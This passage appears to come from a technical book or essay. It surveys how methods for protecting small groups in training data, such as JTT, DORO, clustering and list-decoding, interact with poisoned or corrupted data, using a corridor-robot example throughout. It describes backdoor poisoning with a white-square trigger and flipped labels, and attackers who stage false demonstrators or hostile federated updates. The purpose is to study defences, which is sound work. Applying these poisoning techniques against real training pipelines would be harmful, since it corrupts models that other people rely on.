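In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether such methods can tell a small group from corrupted data. They used the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds, of which 1.2% show waterbirds on land, and the 162,770 in CelebA, of which 0.9% show blond men. They then poisoned 1% or 2% of the data by adding examples designed to teach the model a particular mistake. In the main test, the poisoned images had a white square in one corner and a false label, so that the model would later misclassify other images with the square.

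They tested JTT and GEORGE, a method Sohoni and colleagues published in 2020. GEORGE trains an ordinary model, clusters the examples in each class by the model's internal representation of them, and then applies group DRO to the clusters. The table shows how much of each kind of data the methods selected for extra weight. The first row covers three kinds of poisoning.

| Method and data | Poisoned examples | Smallest group | Large groups |
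|---|---|---|---|
| JTT, Waterbirds | 98–100% | 95–96% | About 5% |
| JTT, CelebA | 99.9% | 96.7% | 9.8% |
| GEORGE, Waterbirds | 98.5% | 93.4% | 12.5% |

Both methods selected nearly all of the smallest group, as intended, but they selected an even larger share of the poisoned images. On CelebA, the white square then fooled JTT's model 97.7% of the time. When the researchers stopped JTT from giving the poisoned images extra weight, the rate fell to 0.3%, and worst-group accuracy hardly changed. On Waterbirds, the same change reduced the rate from 20.4% to 0.5%.

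These small groups are correctly labelled, but they don't follow a convention as the right-keepers do, because a waterbird has the same correct label on any background. The poison is arguably more like a convention, since a white square regularly appears with the same label.

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also tested the opposite response with EPIc, a defence that repeatedly drops examples whose gradients are isolated from the others. EPIc eventually removed almost all of the poison, but also most of the smallest group. On a random tenth of CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 54.8% when the researchers prevented EPIc from dropping under-represented examples and 40.5% when they did not. Average accuracy was about 94% in both cases, so measuring it alone would have missed the difference.

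The harm was smaller in larger datasets. The same comparison gave a loss of 9.2 percentage points on a fifth of CelebA, 3.9 on half of it and 2.3 on the full set, which was less than the variation between runs. Blond men made up about the same share of the data each time, but the full set had ten times as many as the smallest sample. The harm may have shrunk because their gradients became less isolated. A group's absolute size may therefore protect it from this kind of filter, as it does with the local outlier factor.

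The researchers then combined the approaches by using EPIc to flag likely poison and preventing JTT from giving the flagged examples extra weight. Flagging enough examples to push the attack's success below 1% lowered worst-group accuracy by more than 35 percentage points. A perfect filter that flagged only the poison would have kept worst-group accuracy above 80% and the attack's success below 1%. Protecting the small group and resisting the attack are therefore compatible, but EPIc could not identify the poison precisely enough to achieve both.

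### Discarding unusual contributors

Similar defences exist for federated learning, in which people's devices train local copies of a model and send only the changes to a central server. The server normally averages these updates, but robust aggregation limits the influence of unusual ones in case an attacker controls some of the devices. A coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each of the model's internal numbers, while a trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values before averaging. Krum discards whole updates that are far from their nearest neighbours.

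Suppose ten of the corridor's demonstrators send updates in each round, and each update is the rate at which that person goes left. With eight left-keepers and two right-keepers, the plain average is 77%. The median is 95%, and so is a trimmed mean that drops the two highest and two lowest values. If the server picks ten of the 100 people at random, about two thirds of rounds will include at most two right-keepers, and this trimmed mean will exclude them.

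Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues measured how much three such rules reduced accuracy compared with plain averaging. The third rule, SparseFed, keeps only a small share of the model's changes in each round (less than 5% in their experiments).

| Rule | Loss of worst-group accuracy | Loss of average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 23.7 points | −0.2 points |
| Trimmed mean | 45.7 points | 10.6 points |
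| SparseFed | 42.7 points | 19.0 points |
| SparseFed, small groups held by few users | 55.1 points | 12.3 points |

In the first three rows, every user had a similar mix of data, so no user belonged to a minority. The last row is closer to the corridor, because only a tenth of the users had examples from the small groups. SparseFed's results varied by more than 20 points between runs, so the experiment doesn't establish that concentrating a minority among a few users makes matters worse. The median and the trimmed mean were not tested this way.

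Rance and Svoboda (2025), in *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair?*, argue that robust and fair aggregation inherently conflict, because robust aggregation reduces the influence of unusual local models while fair aggregation increases it. They also show why a designer can't just drop the defence. In an image-recognition task with ten users, an attacker who replaced one user's model widened the accuracy gap between favoured and other classes by 85 percentage points. Two robust aggregation rules, Krum and the trimmed mean, each limited the increase to about six points. In the corridor example, a company that accepted every unusual update could protect the right-keepers from exclusion, but it would also let one hostile contributor decide whom the robot serves well.

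### An impossibility result with a gap

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, loss can't separate a legitimate small group from poison. They consider two classes and one background attribute with two values, which makes four correctly labelled groups. The attacker takes examples from the group that is easiest for the first model and reverses their labels.

If the model gives the correct label an average probability of M in the easiest group, it gives the reversed labels an average probability of 1 − M. The proof assumes that reversed labels are too rare for the model to learn them well, so they would receive an average probability below M in every group. The correct labels in every group must then receive more than 1 − M. On average, the poison is therefore harder to fit than any legitimate group, however small.

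The final step concerns individual examples. It assumes that the probabilities for poisoned and legitimate examples are independent and vary around their averages with the same standard deviation, σ. Let D be the gap between the two averages. If

σ ≤ (D/2) × √(1/√(1 − δ) − 1),

then a random legitimate example has a lower loss than a random poisoned one with a probability above 1 − δ. For a probability of 90%, σ must be less than about 12% of D, so both sets of examples must be tightly bunched.

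This shows that a method that amplifies everything above a threshold will amplify the poison if it amplifies the small group. But it does not show that the two can't be separated. If poisoned examples nearly always have higher loss than the small group, the designer could set two thresholds, discard the examples above the upper one and amplify those in between, which would work under the theorem's assumptions.

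The result also depends on which examples the attacker alters. In CelebA, attacks on JTT that altered examples from the two easiest groups succeeded more than 97% of the time, while an attack that altered examples of blond men, the hardest group, succeeded 0.1% of the time. The result also does not cover the corridor with a single policy, where a left-keeper's slip and a right-keeper's habitual pass have exactly the same loss, so no pair of thresholds can separate them.

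### Dropping the extremes first

Zhai and colleagues had already proposed a method that works like two thresholds. DORO, short for distributional and outlier robust optimization, repeats four steps:

1. Compute the loss of every example in a random batch.
2. Set aside the fraction ε with the highest loss.
3. Find the fraction α of the remaining examples with the highest loss.
4. Adjust the model to lower the average loss of those examples.

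An example that DORO sets aside in one batch can return in a later one if its loss has fallen.

The table shows the worst-group accuracy that Zhai and colleagues measured. Their groups differ from those in the JTT experiments, so the figures are not directly comparable.

| Data | Ordinary training | DRO | DORO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% |
| Online comments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% |
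| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% |

DORO trains without group labels, but its reported success depends on them, because the best model was chosen by its worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. The DORO paper reports that choosing a good model without these labels was very hard.

Whether DORO helps a consistent minority depends first on whether the real errors have a higher loss than the minority's examples. Suppose faulty tracking makes 5% of the corridor passes appear to go through a wall, while the rest are still 77% left and 23% right. The table shows the policy DORO would learn with α = 0.2, starting from an ordinary policy fitted to all the data.

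| Fraction removed (ε) | Left | Right | Through the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary DRO) | 37.5% | 37.5% | 25% |
| 5% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 15% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 20% | 57% | 43% | 0% |
| 25% | 88% | 12% | 0% |
| 27% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Ordinary DRO would send the robot towards the wall a quarter of the time. Removing the 5% of examples with the highest loss fixes this without reducing the right-keepers' influence, because passes through the wall are rarer than rightward ones and so have a higher loss. Removing more than 5% starts to discard rightward passes, and removing 27% discards them all.

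The smaller the minority, the less room for error the designer has in choosing how much to cut. If only five of the 100 people kept right, a cut of just over 14% would remove every rightward pass. In the poisoned Waterbirds data, 1% of the examples were poison and 1.2% belonged to the smallest group. Even if the poison always had the higher loss, a cut below 1% would leave some of it in the data, and a cut of 2.2% could remove that whole group. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues did not test DORO.

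DORO can't help if the errors look like the minority's behaviour. If the only errors are slips and everyone shares one policy, DORO removes mostly habitual passes, as trimming does. If faulty tracking recorded right-keepers' passes as leftward, those errors would have a low loss, and DORO would remove correct rightward passes before removing the errors.

Results on CelebA fit this account. As Zhai and colleagues raised ε, worst-group accuracy rose and then fell, peaking at ε = 0.5%. They suggest that about 0.5% of the data is noise. The smallest group is only about 0.8% of the data, so higher values of ε may also have begun to remove its members.

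Zhai and colleagues prove a limit on the worst-off group's average loss when a fraction ε of the data is corrupted. It is at most the larger of three times DORO's own objective and

(3σ/α) × √(ε/(1 − ε)),

where α is the smallest group's share and σ² is an upper limit on the average squared loss in the clean data. With 1% corruption, this second quantity is about 1.5σ for a group that supplies 20% of the data, but 30σ for one that supplies 1%. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the groups that an excessive cut is most likely to erase.

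### Weighting examples by their gradients

Li and colleagues argue that a high loss is a poor guide to which examples deserve more weight, because training on a hard example may do nothing for the other people whom the model serves badly. Their method, intrinsic reweighting, first computes the gradient of the average loss of the worst-off fraction α. It then gives each example a weight proportional to

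max(0, g_worst · g_i),

where g_worst is that gradient and g_i is the example's own. The dot product is positive if training on the example would also help the worst-off fraction. An example with a modest loss can therefore receive a large weight, and one with a high loss can receive none.

The table compares worst-group accuracy on four datasets. Blind Pareto Fairness learns larger weights for examples with higher losses, while the method in the last column uses group labels.

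| Data | DRO | Blind Pareto Fairness | Intrinsic reweighting | With group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 69.9% | 76.9% | 79.8% | 81.2% |
| Law exams | 57.1% | 75.9% | 77.4% | 78.7% |
| COMPAS | 48.8% | 56.4% | 64.6% | 63.9% |
| CelebA | 64.8% | 90.3% | 91.1% | 91.6% |

In the corridor, habitual and accidental passes on the right push the policy in the same direction, so the gradient can't be used to tell them apart. If the robot favours the left, both receive the same weight and leftward passes receive none. Once the robot favours the right, the weights reverse. The policy would settle near 50%, as it does with ordinary DRO.

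A second version, IRWO, first removes examples whose gradients don't belong to any dense cluster. Li and colleagues run this step on the whole training set because, in a small batch, it might mistake minority examples for outliers. In a batch of 128, a group that supplies 1% of the data has only one or two members, too few to form a cluster. Clustering the whole training set should protect a group with many similar members, but slips that resemble a convention will join its cluster. On COMPAS, overall accuracy was 66.9% with IRWO and 66.3% without outlier removal, a difference smaller than the variation between runs.

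### Trusted examples from every group

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues leave open whether a small set of trusted examples could separate a minority from poison. Some existing defences use between 10 and 1,000 clean examples to judge the rest. But a random draw may miss the minority. For example, 100 random images from Waterbirds would have a 30% chance of containing no waterbird on land. The researchers suggest that a set balanced across groups and free of poison might work, but warn that it could be hard to collect.

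*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) provides some evidence for this approach. Its method uses a small set of examples with group labels to decide how much weight the remaining examples get. It gave almost all the mislabelled minority examples a weight close to zero, and gave most of the correctly labelled ones more weight than examples from other groups, a distinction that JTT failed to make. Worst-group accuracy fell only slightly when 40% of the labels in the held-out data were wrong. However, the method assumes that somebody has carefully checked the small set.

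Checking the labels in a trusted set may not be enough if the set contains very few members of a group. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) points out that a few examples may not represent their group. Leading methods did much worse when the minority examples in the test data differed from those in training, even when the researchers had only split the same dataset differently. For example, a trusted set with three right-keepers might include only people who keep right in wide corridors.

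The company could instead collect trusted passes from many left-keepers and right-keepers in equal numbers. A method that relied on this set should not discard either convention, but a single policy trained to match it would still choose a side at random. To follow both conventions, the company would need a model that can respond differently to each group.

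## Modelling several conventions instead of one

A model can treat right-keepers and left-keepers differently only if something in the data distinguishes them. Visitor badges would be enough, but few groups with a shared convention have such a visible marker. A program can sometimes identify the groups from behaviour alone, as long as the data include the same people more than once.

### When data reveal a second convention

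Suppose the company records a single pass by each of its 100 people. On average, 77 go left and 23 go right. There may be 80 left-keepers and 20 right-keepers, who all go the other way 5% of the time, or everyone may have the same weak habit of going left 77% of the time. Both explanations fit the data equally well, and recording 100,000 people once each would not distinguish them.

A second pass by each person starts to separate them, because people with settled habits repeat themselves.

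| Two passes by one person | Two conventions | One weak habit |
|---|---|---|
| Both left | 72% | 59% |
| One of each | 10% | 35% |
| Both right | 18% | 5% |

Data from two passes are also evidence against the models that give each person an expertise score. In those models, each person goes right at most half the time, so the chance of going right on both passes is at most half the chance of going right on a given pass. At most 11.5% of the whole group would therefore go right twice, compared with 18% under two conventions.

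But two passes per person aren't enough to identify the conventions. The first column would look the same if 71% of people always went left and the other 29% went left about a fifth of the time. The two-convention model has three unknowns: the minority's share and each group's rate of going left. The column contains only two independent numbers, because its entries add up to 100%. A third pass by each person would provide the third number needed.

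With 20 passes each, the evidence for separate policies becomes overwhelming. The usual measure is the log-likelihood in nats, where a gain of one nat makes the data about 2.7 times as probable. The shared policy with expertise scores averaged −0.297 nats per pass, and separate policies for the two groups averaged −0.199. The gain of 0.099 nats per pass, or about 198 nats over 2,000 passes, comes entirely from the 20 right-keepers. A typical right-keeper's 20 passes are about 20,000 times as probable under a habit of keeping right as under a coin toss.

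This comparison uses hindsight to place everyone in the right group. A model that has to allow for either group loses about half a nat per person, which leaves a gain of 148 nats. People may also be less consistent than those in the corridor. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a finding that annotators answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If walkers changed sides that often between two passes, the gain would fall from 198 nats to 111, which is still far more than enough.

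The test requires knowing who made each pass and using a model that allows more than one correct answer. Without names, the recordings show only 1,540 passes to the left and 460 to the right. A weak tendency to pass left, shared by everyone, would fit these totals perfectly. Models with expertise scores use the names and repeated passes, but they allow only one correct answer, so they can represent a right-keeper only as someone who behaves at random.

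One person can also follow more than one convention. In the Beijing experiment described earlier, most people went left on some crossings and right on others. A model with two fixed groups would have to put such a person in one group or in both at once. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) instead lets a person switch between several reward functions over time, with a fixed probability for each kind of switch.

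### Grouping people by what they seem to want

Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011), in *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, combined inverse reinforcement learning with clustering. They contrast their method with earlier work on several experts, most of which assumed that everyone has the same goal and differs only in reliability. The designer chooses a number of clusters, K, and the program gives each cluster j a random starting reward θ_j and a share ρ_j of the population. It then repeats two steps, a procedure called expectation-maximization:

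1. For each demonstration i, calculate the probability z_ij that it belongs to cluster j. This is proportional to ρ_j × the product of π_j(a|s) over the recorded actions, where π_j is the policy that the cluster's reward implies.
2. Set each ρ_j to the average of z_ij over all demonstrations. Then re-estimate each cluster's reward from all the demonstrations, weighting each one by z_ij.

Suppose each person's 20 passes in the corridor form one demonstration, and the first cluster initially goes left 60% of the time and the second 40%. A typical left-keeper, with 19 passes to the left and one to the right, is 1.5¹⁸, or about 1,500, times as likely to come from the first cluster as from the second. The program therefore puts nearly all the left-keepers in the first cluster and nearly all the right-keepers in the second. After one round, the clusters go left about 95% and 5% of the time and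 account for about 80% and 20% of the demonstrations. The inferred reward favours the left in the first cluster and the right in the second, by the same amount.

The method treats a group of 20 the same as a group of 80 when it estimates rewards. The larger group's only advantage is its larger ρ, which matters when a person's record is short or ambiguous. But the company has to link each person's passes, as it did with multi-modal constraint learning.

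The result also depends on the starting point. If both clusters began with the same reward and the same share, every z_ij would be one half and the program would never separate them. *LiMIIRL* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) proposes first clustering the demonstrations by simple features and starting from those clusters. Here, the share of a person's passes that went left would be enough for that first clustering.

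Babeş-Vroman and colleagues tested the method on a five-by-five grid with puddles. Of 12 demonstrations, five came from an expert who avoided puddles and seven from one who ignored them. With the number of clusters, K, set to 5, the program produced two distinct policies and three duplicates of them, so the extra clusters did no harm in this small test.

In another experiment, a person drove a simulated car in four styles. In the first, the driver avoided collisions and stayed on the road. In the second, the driver avoided collisions but didn't try to stay on the road. In the other two, the driver deliberately hit every car. The program grouped the drives into clusters, then used the driver's actions so far in a new drive of the second style to estimate which clusters it matched. It performed better than a program that learned from the new drive alone and one that pooled all the styles.

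A corridor robot could use its clusters in the same way. Before it knows anything about a person, it assumes an 80% chance that they keep left, so it goes left. If it sees them pass someone else on the right, the chance that they keep right rises from 20% to 83%, and a second such pass raises it to 99%. The robot can then keep right with that person. This solves the problem of the robot that chose its side at random, but only for people it can observe beforehand or recognise.

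A designer may not know how many conventions to expect. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) infers the number using a method based on the Chinese restaurant process, in which each new demonstration either joins an existing cluster, with a probability proportional to its size, or starts a new one. Suppose one cluster already contains 80 left-keepers and a new cluster has the weight of one person. If the next person goes right once, the odds are eight to one that they are a left-keeper who slipped. After two rightward passes, the odds are slightly in favour of a new cluster, and after three they are 25 to one in favour. The preference for large clusters therefore means that a small group is recognised only a few observations later, if its members are as consistent as the right-keepers.

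Real tasks are harder to model than corridors, and *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) notes that most methods of this kind handle only discrete situations, such as squares on a grid. One of its examples is a program that grouped students by their behaviour, described by 17 discrete features.

### Removing errors inside each cluster

Once the program has found the clusters, it can apply a robust method to each separately. When the company trimmed the pooled data at a clean fraction of 0.95, more than four fifths of the passes it removed were right-keepers' habitual ones, and the rest were slips. If the company instead clusters first and then trims 5% of each cluster, it removes only slips, about 80 by left-keepers and 20 by right-keepers out of the 2,000 passes.

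A wrong estimate of the error rate also does less damage when each cluster is trimmed separately. If the company trimmed 20% of each cluster, it would remove all the slips and some intended passes, but the remaining passes in each cluster would still follow that cluster's convention. Trimming 20% of the pooled data removed 83% of the right-keepers' passes.

Trimming can still erase a convention within a convention. Suppose two of the right-keepers always stop to let others go first. If K is 2, the program groups them with the other right-keepers, and trimming then removes their stops as errors. To keep the stops, the company would have to increase K or let the program start new clusters, but with enough clusters the program would be modelling the quirks of individuals.

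### Grouping annotators by agreement

Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, cluster annotators using only their labels and anonymous identifiers. NUTMEG, by comparison, needs to know each annotator's group. Their method works as follows:

1. For each pair of annotators, find the items that both labelled and measure their agreement. For tasks with one label per item, the measure is Cohen's kappa, (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e the rate expected by chance.
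2. Subtract the agreement from 1 to get a distance, and group annotators who are close together.
3. Take a majority vote within each cluster on each item, with an extra annotator to break ties.
4. Train models to predict each cluster's labels, then take a majority vote over their predictions.

In the corridor example, where people label clips polite or rude, two left-keepers agree on 90.5% of clips. Chance agreement is 50%, so their kappa is 0.81 and their distance (one minus kappa) is 0.19. A left-keeper and a right-keeper agree on 9.5%, which gives a kappa of −0.81 and a distance of 1.81. Any reasonable clustering program would separate the two groups.

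The groups are much harder to tell apart if they disagree about only a fifth of the clips. Suppose each pair of people has labelled ten of the same clips. Pairs from the same group agree on about nine of them on average, but 23% of pairs from different groups agree that often too. Pairs may also share very few clips. If three of the 100 people, chosen at random, label each clip, the company needs 16,500 clips before the average pair shares ten.

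The last step of the method brings back the original problem. Belay and colleagues usually form as many clusters as the smallest number of labels on any item, and prefer an odd number to avoid ties. They used three clusters in nearly all their tests. With three clusters in the corridor, the program would have to split one of the two groups, probably the left-keepers, and the two left-keeping clusters would then outvote the right-keeping one. If it split the right-keepers instead, 20 people would outvote 80.

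Belay and colleagues assembled 40 datasets in 18 languages, covering sentiment, emotion and hate speech. In 13 of the 15 datasets where they compared clusters with individual annotators, the best model of annotator clusters beat both a model trained on majority votes and the best model of individual annotators. The largest gains were on Nigerian Pidgin posts, where the score (out of 100, counting each class equally) was 71.8 with clusters, 50.0 with individual annotators and 23.5 with majority votes. The results suggest that clusters make better use of data in which some annotators labelled very few posts. But because every model was scored by how well it predicted the majority vote, the results don't show whether the models preserved any minority's judgements.

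Clusters can also be very uneven. In the Pidgin data, two of the three contributed 9,736 and 8,208 labels, and the third only 1,266. A small cluster gives a model little to learn from, and reassigning one member can change the cluster considerably.

### Recorded groups and privacy

The company could avoid some of this uncertainty by asking people where they grew up, but background is an imperfect guide to habit. Suppose 30 of the 100 people come from a country where most people keep right, but only 15 of those 30 do so themselves, along with five of the other 70. A separate policy for each background would improve the fit only about a quarter as much as grouping people by their actual habits. The robot would also choose its side at random with everyone from that country, including the 15 who keep left.

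Xu and Jurgens warn against this kind of inference. They cite work in which demographic traits did not consistently explain how people labelled texts on less socially sensitive tasks, and adding these traits to a model helped little. Moral values influenced judgements of offensiveness more than geography or culture did.

Grouping by behaviour avoids asking for nationality or religion, but it still creates privacy risks. The program needs 20 passes that it can link to one person, so the company has to follow people through the building or assign them lasting identifiers. The clusters can also reveal information that nobody asked for, such as people's religion if only members of one religion avoid the memorial courtyard. Members of smaller groups are easier to identify, and they also have the most to gain from a separate model.

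### Returning a list of answers

Clustering usually assumes that every person belongs to a group with a well-behaved habit. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) asked what a program can learn if only a fraction α of the data is good and the rest could be anything. If α is one half, the bad data may be an exact copy of the good data shifted elsewhere, in which case a program can't tell from the data which half is good, but it can still return an answer for each half.

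A problem is solvable by list-decodable learning if an efficient program can return at most m answers, at least one of which is within a stated error ε of the truth. The idea comes from the theory of error-correcting codes, where Elias and Wozencraft proposed in the 1950s that the receiver of a badly garbled message should list every message that could have produced it (*List Learning with Attribute Noise*, 2020).

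The list of candidates must grow as the good fraction of the data, γ, shrinks. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025) explains that the data can contain 1/γ widely separated clusters, any of which could be the real one. If γ is 20%, there can be five such clusters.

In the corridor example, this approach drops the assumption that most demonstrators are experts. Suppose the company says only that at least 20% of the people are good demonstrators with similar habits. Both the left-keepers and the right-keepers fit that description, so the list must contain an answer close to each group's habit. Charikar and colleagues make the same point about mixtures in general, where each group in turn can be treated as the good data and the others as bad.

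The method still requires each person's passes to be combined into one data point. If every pass were a separate data point, the good fifth could be all leftward or all rightward, since at least 20 of every 100 passes go each way, and the list would have to cover every possible habit. With 20 passes per person, the gap between the two groups' average rates is about 18 times the typical variation between people in the same group.

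Charikar and colleagues also describe how a small set of data verified to come from the good source can be used to choose from the list. The number of verified points needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. Suppose 95% of passes go left under one candidate and 5% under the other. One verified leftward pass favours the first candidate by 19 to one, and two favour it by 361 to one.

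But this assumes that one source is good and the others aren't. If the company verified a few passes by left-keepers, the program would reject the right-keepers' answer with high confidence. A company that considers both conventions acceptable should keep both answers and choose between them only when the robot meets someone.

When the groups are small, keeping the whole list can mean keeping false conventions. *Robust Mixture Learning when Outliers Overwhelm Small Groups* (2024) shows that bad data can imitate extra groups, so a list that covers every real group must have more entries than there are real groups. If the company wanted to protect any group of at least 5% of its demonstrators, an attacker who controlled 20% of the records could add four false groups. The list would then contain the right-keepers' convention and four false ones, and the company could not tell from the data alone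 which were real.

### Small groups and corrupted data

Knowing everyone's group does not remove the danger. Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, studied programs that are given each example's group and are meant to be both accurate and fair. In their setting, an adversary can replace each example with anything, independently with probability ε. They measure unfairness as the difference between two groups in how often the classifier gives a positive answer, such as approving a loan.

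They prove that for some learning problems, whatever program the designer uses, an adversary has at least an even chance of adding

min(ε/(2P₀), 1)

to the unfairness, where P₀ is the smaller group's share of the population. With 1% corruption, the increase is 2.5 percentage points for a group of 20%, 10 points for a group of 5% and 50 points for a group of 1%. In these cases the resulting classifier is as accurate as any available, so nobody would notice a problem by checking its overall accuracy. Konstantinov and Lampert add that such a bias can go unnoticed for a long time where a company, for privacy reasons, doesn't collect people's group membership when it uses the model.

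The proof uses two imaginary populations for which different classifiers are best. The populations differ only in a few rare kinds of example, and the adversary adds false examples until the data from both look identical. A program that chooses a good classifier for one population must then choose a bad one for the other, however much data it has. The corridor data were ambiguous in the same way, because different pairs of good and bad sources all produced 77% leftward passes.

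These are worst cases, and a convention is not the same as a rate of positive answers. The result also doesn't apply to some problems, because a classifier that gives everyone the same answer is always fair in this sense. But the dependence on ε/P₀ applies to small conventions too. If 1% of the records are false and a group supplies 1% of the records, there can be as many false examples of the group's behaviour as true ones. Konstantinov and Lampert also describe algorithms that come within a constant factor of the limit, so a better algorithm can't help much in the worst case. They stress careful data collection instead.

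### Why consistency is not enough

The simulated car shows the main weakness of clustering. Two of the four driving styles involved hitting every other car, and nothing in the method would rank them below the safe one. Those drivers were consistent, so their behaviour implied a clear reward for collisions. People who regularly cross at a red light would also get their own cluster, as would six left-keepers filmed by the same reversed camera.

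Suppose an attacker adds twenty false demonstrators who consistently walk down the middle of the corridor and block it. Trimming would probably remove them along with the right-keepers, but clustering would give them their own model. Filtering the data before clustering would face the same difficulty as the combined defences that could not flag poison without also flagging the smallest group. Clustering still limits the damage, because the false demonstrators don't change what the robot learns from anyone else. The robot would block the corridor only for people who behaved like the false demonstrators.

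The 198 nats are therefore evidence that a second habit exists. Deciding whether that habit is legitimate takes a different kind of evidence, because the figure would be just as large if the twenty people had all misread the same instruction.

### Asking people for their reasons

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate mistakes from valid disagreement by asking annotators to explain their labels. The task was to decide whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of statements and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label, producing 1,933 labels with reasons. At least a month later, the same four people read all the reasons, including their own, with names removed, and judged whether each one made sense for its label.

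Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if nobody who gave it stands by their own reason. In one pair of statements, the first was that a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for a preprint, and the second was that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two annotators noted that the first statement gives no maximum price, so the second might or might not be true. Another labelled the pair a contradiction because 5 or 6 cents is not $5, but later rejected this reason. The label therefore counted as an error, although two annotators, a majority of this person's peers, still accepted the reason.

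Much of the disagreement remained after the annotators reconsidered their own reasons, 88.6% of which they upheld. Of the 878 different labels given to the 500 pairs, 129 turned out to be errors, which left an average of 1.5 valid labels per pair.

The researchers then tested how well other methods could find the 129 errors. The table shows average precision, which would be 100% for a method that ranked all the errors above all the valid labels.

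| Evidence used to rank the labels | Average precision |
|---|---|
| None (random order) | 14.7% |
| Low probability during training | 22.8% |
| GPT-4's rating of the reasons | 31.3% |
| Votes of 100 crowd workers | 32.5% |
| Votes of the four annotators | 40.8% |
| Number of approvals by peers | 46.5% |
| Votes of the four annotators, with ties broken by training probability | 50.4% |

Trimming relies on high loss, which amounts to a low probability during training. Ranking labels by this signal was only slightly better than ordering them at random. The number of votes for a label was much more informative, and a label that only one person chose was more likely to be a mistake. But even the count of peer approvals was a poor filter, since 53 of the 100 labels it ranked as most suspicious were valid. Newer models might do better than GPT-4, which dates from 2023.

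In the corridor example, the company could show people videos of their own passes a month later. Most left-keepers would presumably call their passes on the right mistakes, while right-keepers would say they meant theirs. Their answers would separate mistakes from a different convention, which a program with one shared policy cannot do. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) similarly uses VariErr's two rounds to estimate how much disagreement comes from difficult items and how much from stable differences between annotators.

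The procedure is slow. Each annotator spent about 41 hours, or roughly 20 minutes per pair of statements. People also can't always explain a habit such as keeping to the right. After reading three colleagues' reasons, an annotator may drop a sound judgement because nobody else shared it. An annotator who sincerely misunderstands the task will stand by the mistake.

### Comparing the evidence for legitimacy

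The company has three practical ways to check a cluster. It can measure outcomes, ask the demonstrators for reasons, or ask other members of the group whether they recognise the behaviour. The table shows what each check would probably find.

| Consistent behaviour | Outcomes | Reasons | Review by the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping right | As safe as keeping left | People stand by the habit | Members recognise it |
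| Avoiding the memorial | Same as crossing | People mention the dead | Members confirm the taboo |
| Crossing at red | More dangerous | People say it saves time | Members may approve |
| Reversed camera | Nothing unusual | People disown the recordings | No group recognises it |
| Staged by an attacker | Harmful, if the tests cover it | Attacker invents some | False members vouch for it |

Outcomes are the best evidence when the task has a clear aim, such as crossing the road safely, but they depend on who takes part. In the corridor, Demo-SCORE favoured whichever side suited the people the robot practised with, so a fair test would need to include both groups. Outcomes also don't show whether it is acceptable to walk across the memorial, because doing so causes no delay or damage.

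People's reasons for a behaviour can reveal a purpose that the company didn't think to measure, and they expose recording faults that don't show up in outcomes. Reasons are weak evidence that a behaviour is safe, since people can have sincere reasons for taking risks.

Review works best when the reviewers know the practice. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which members of a community interpreted gang-related language differently from academic annotators. In VariErr, the reviewers were simply the other annotators. If three reviewers were chosen at random from the other people in the corridor, they would include no right-keeper about half the time. Reviewers from the same cluster would understand the habit but also share its mistakes. Checking that the demonstrators are real and independent people may help more than review against a planned attack.

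These checks can't settle every case, even together. Xu and Jurgens observe that most work on fairness in this field describes how a model's performance differs between groups, without deciding what the differences ought to be. At the memorial, the company could establish that 20 people avoid the courtyard out of respect for the dead and that others in their community feel the same. It would still have to decide whether a robot should go round the courtyard when the other 80 people see no reason to.
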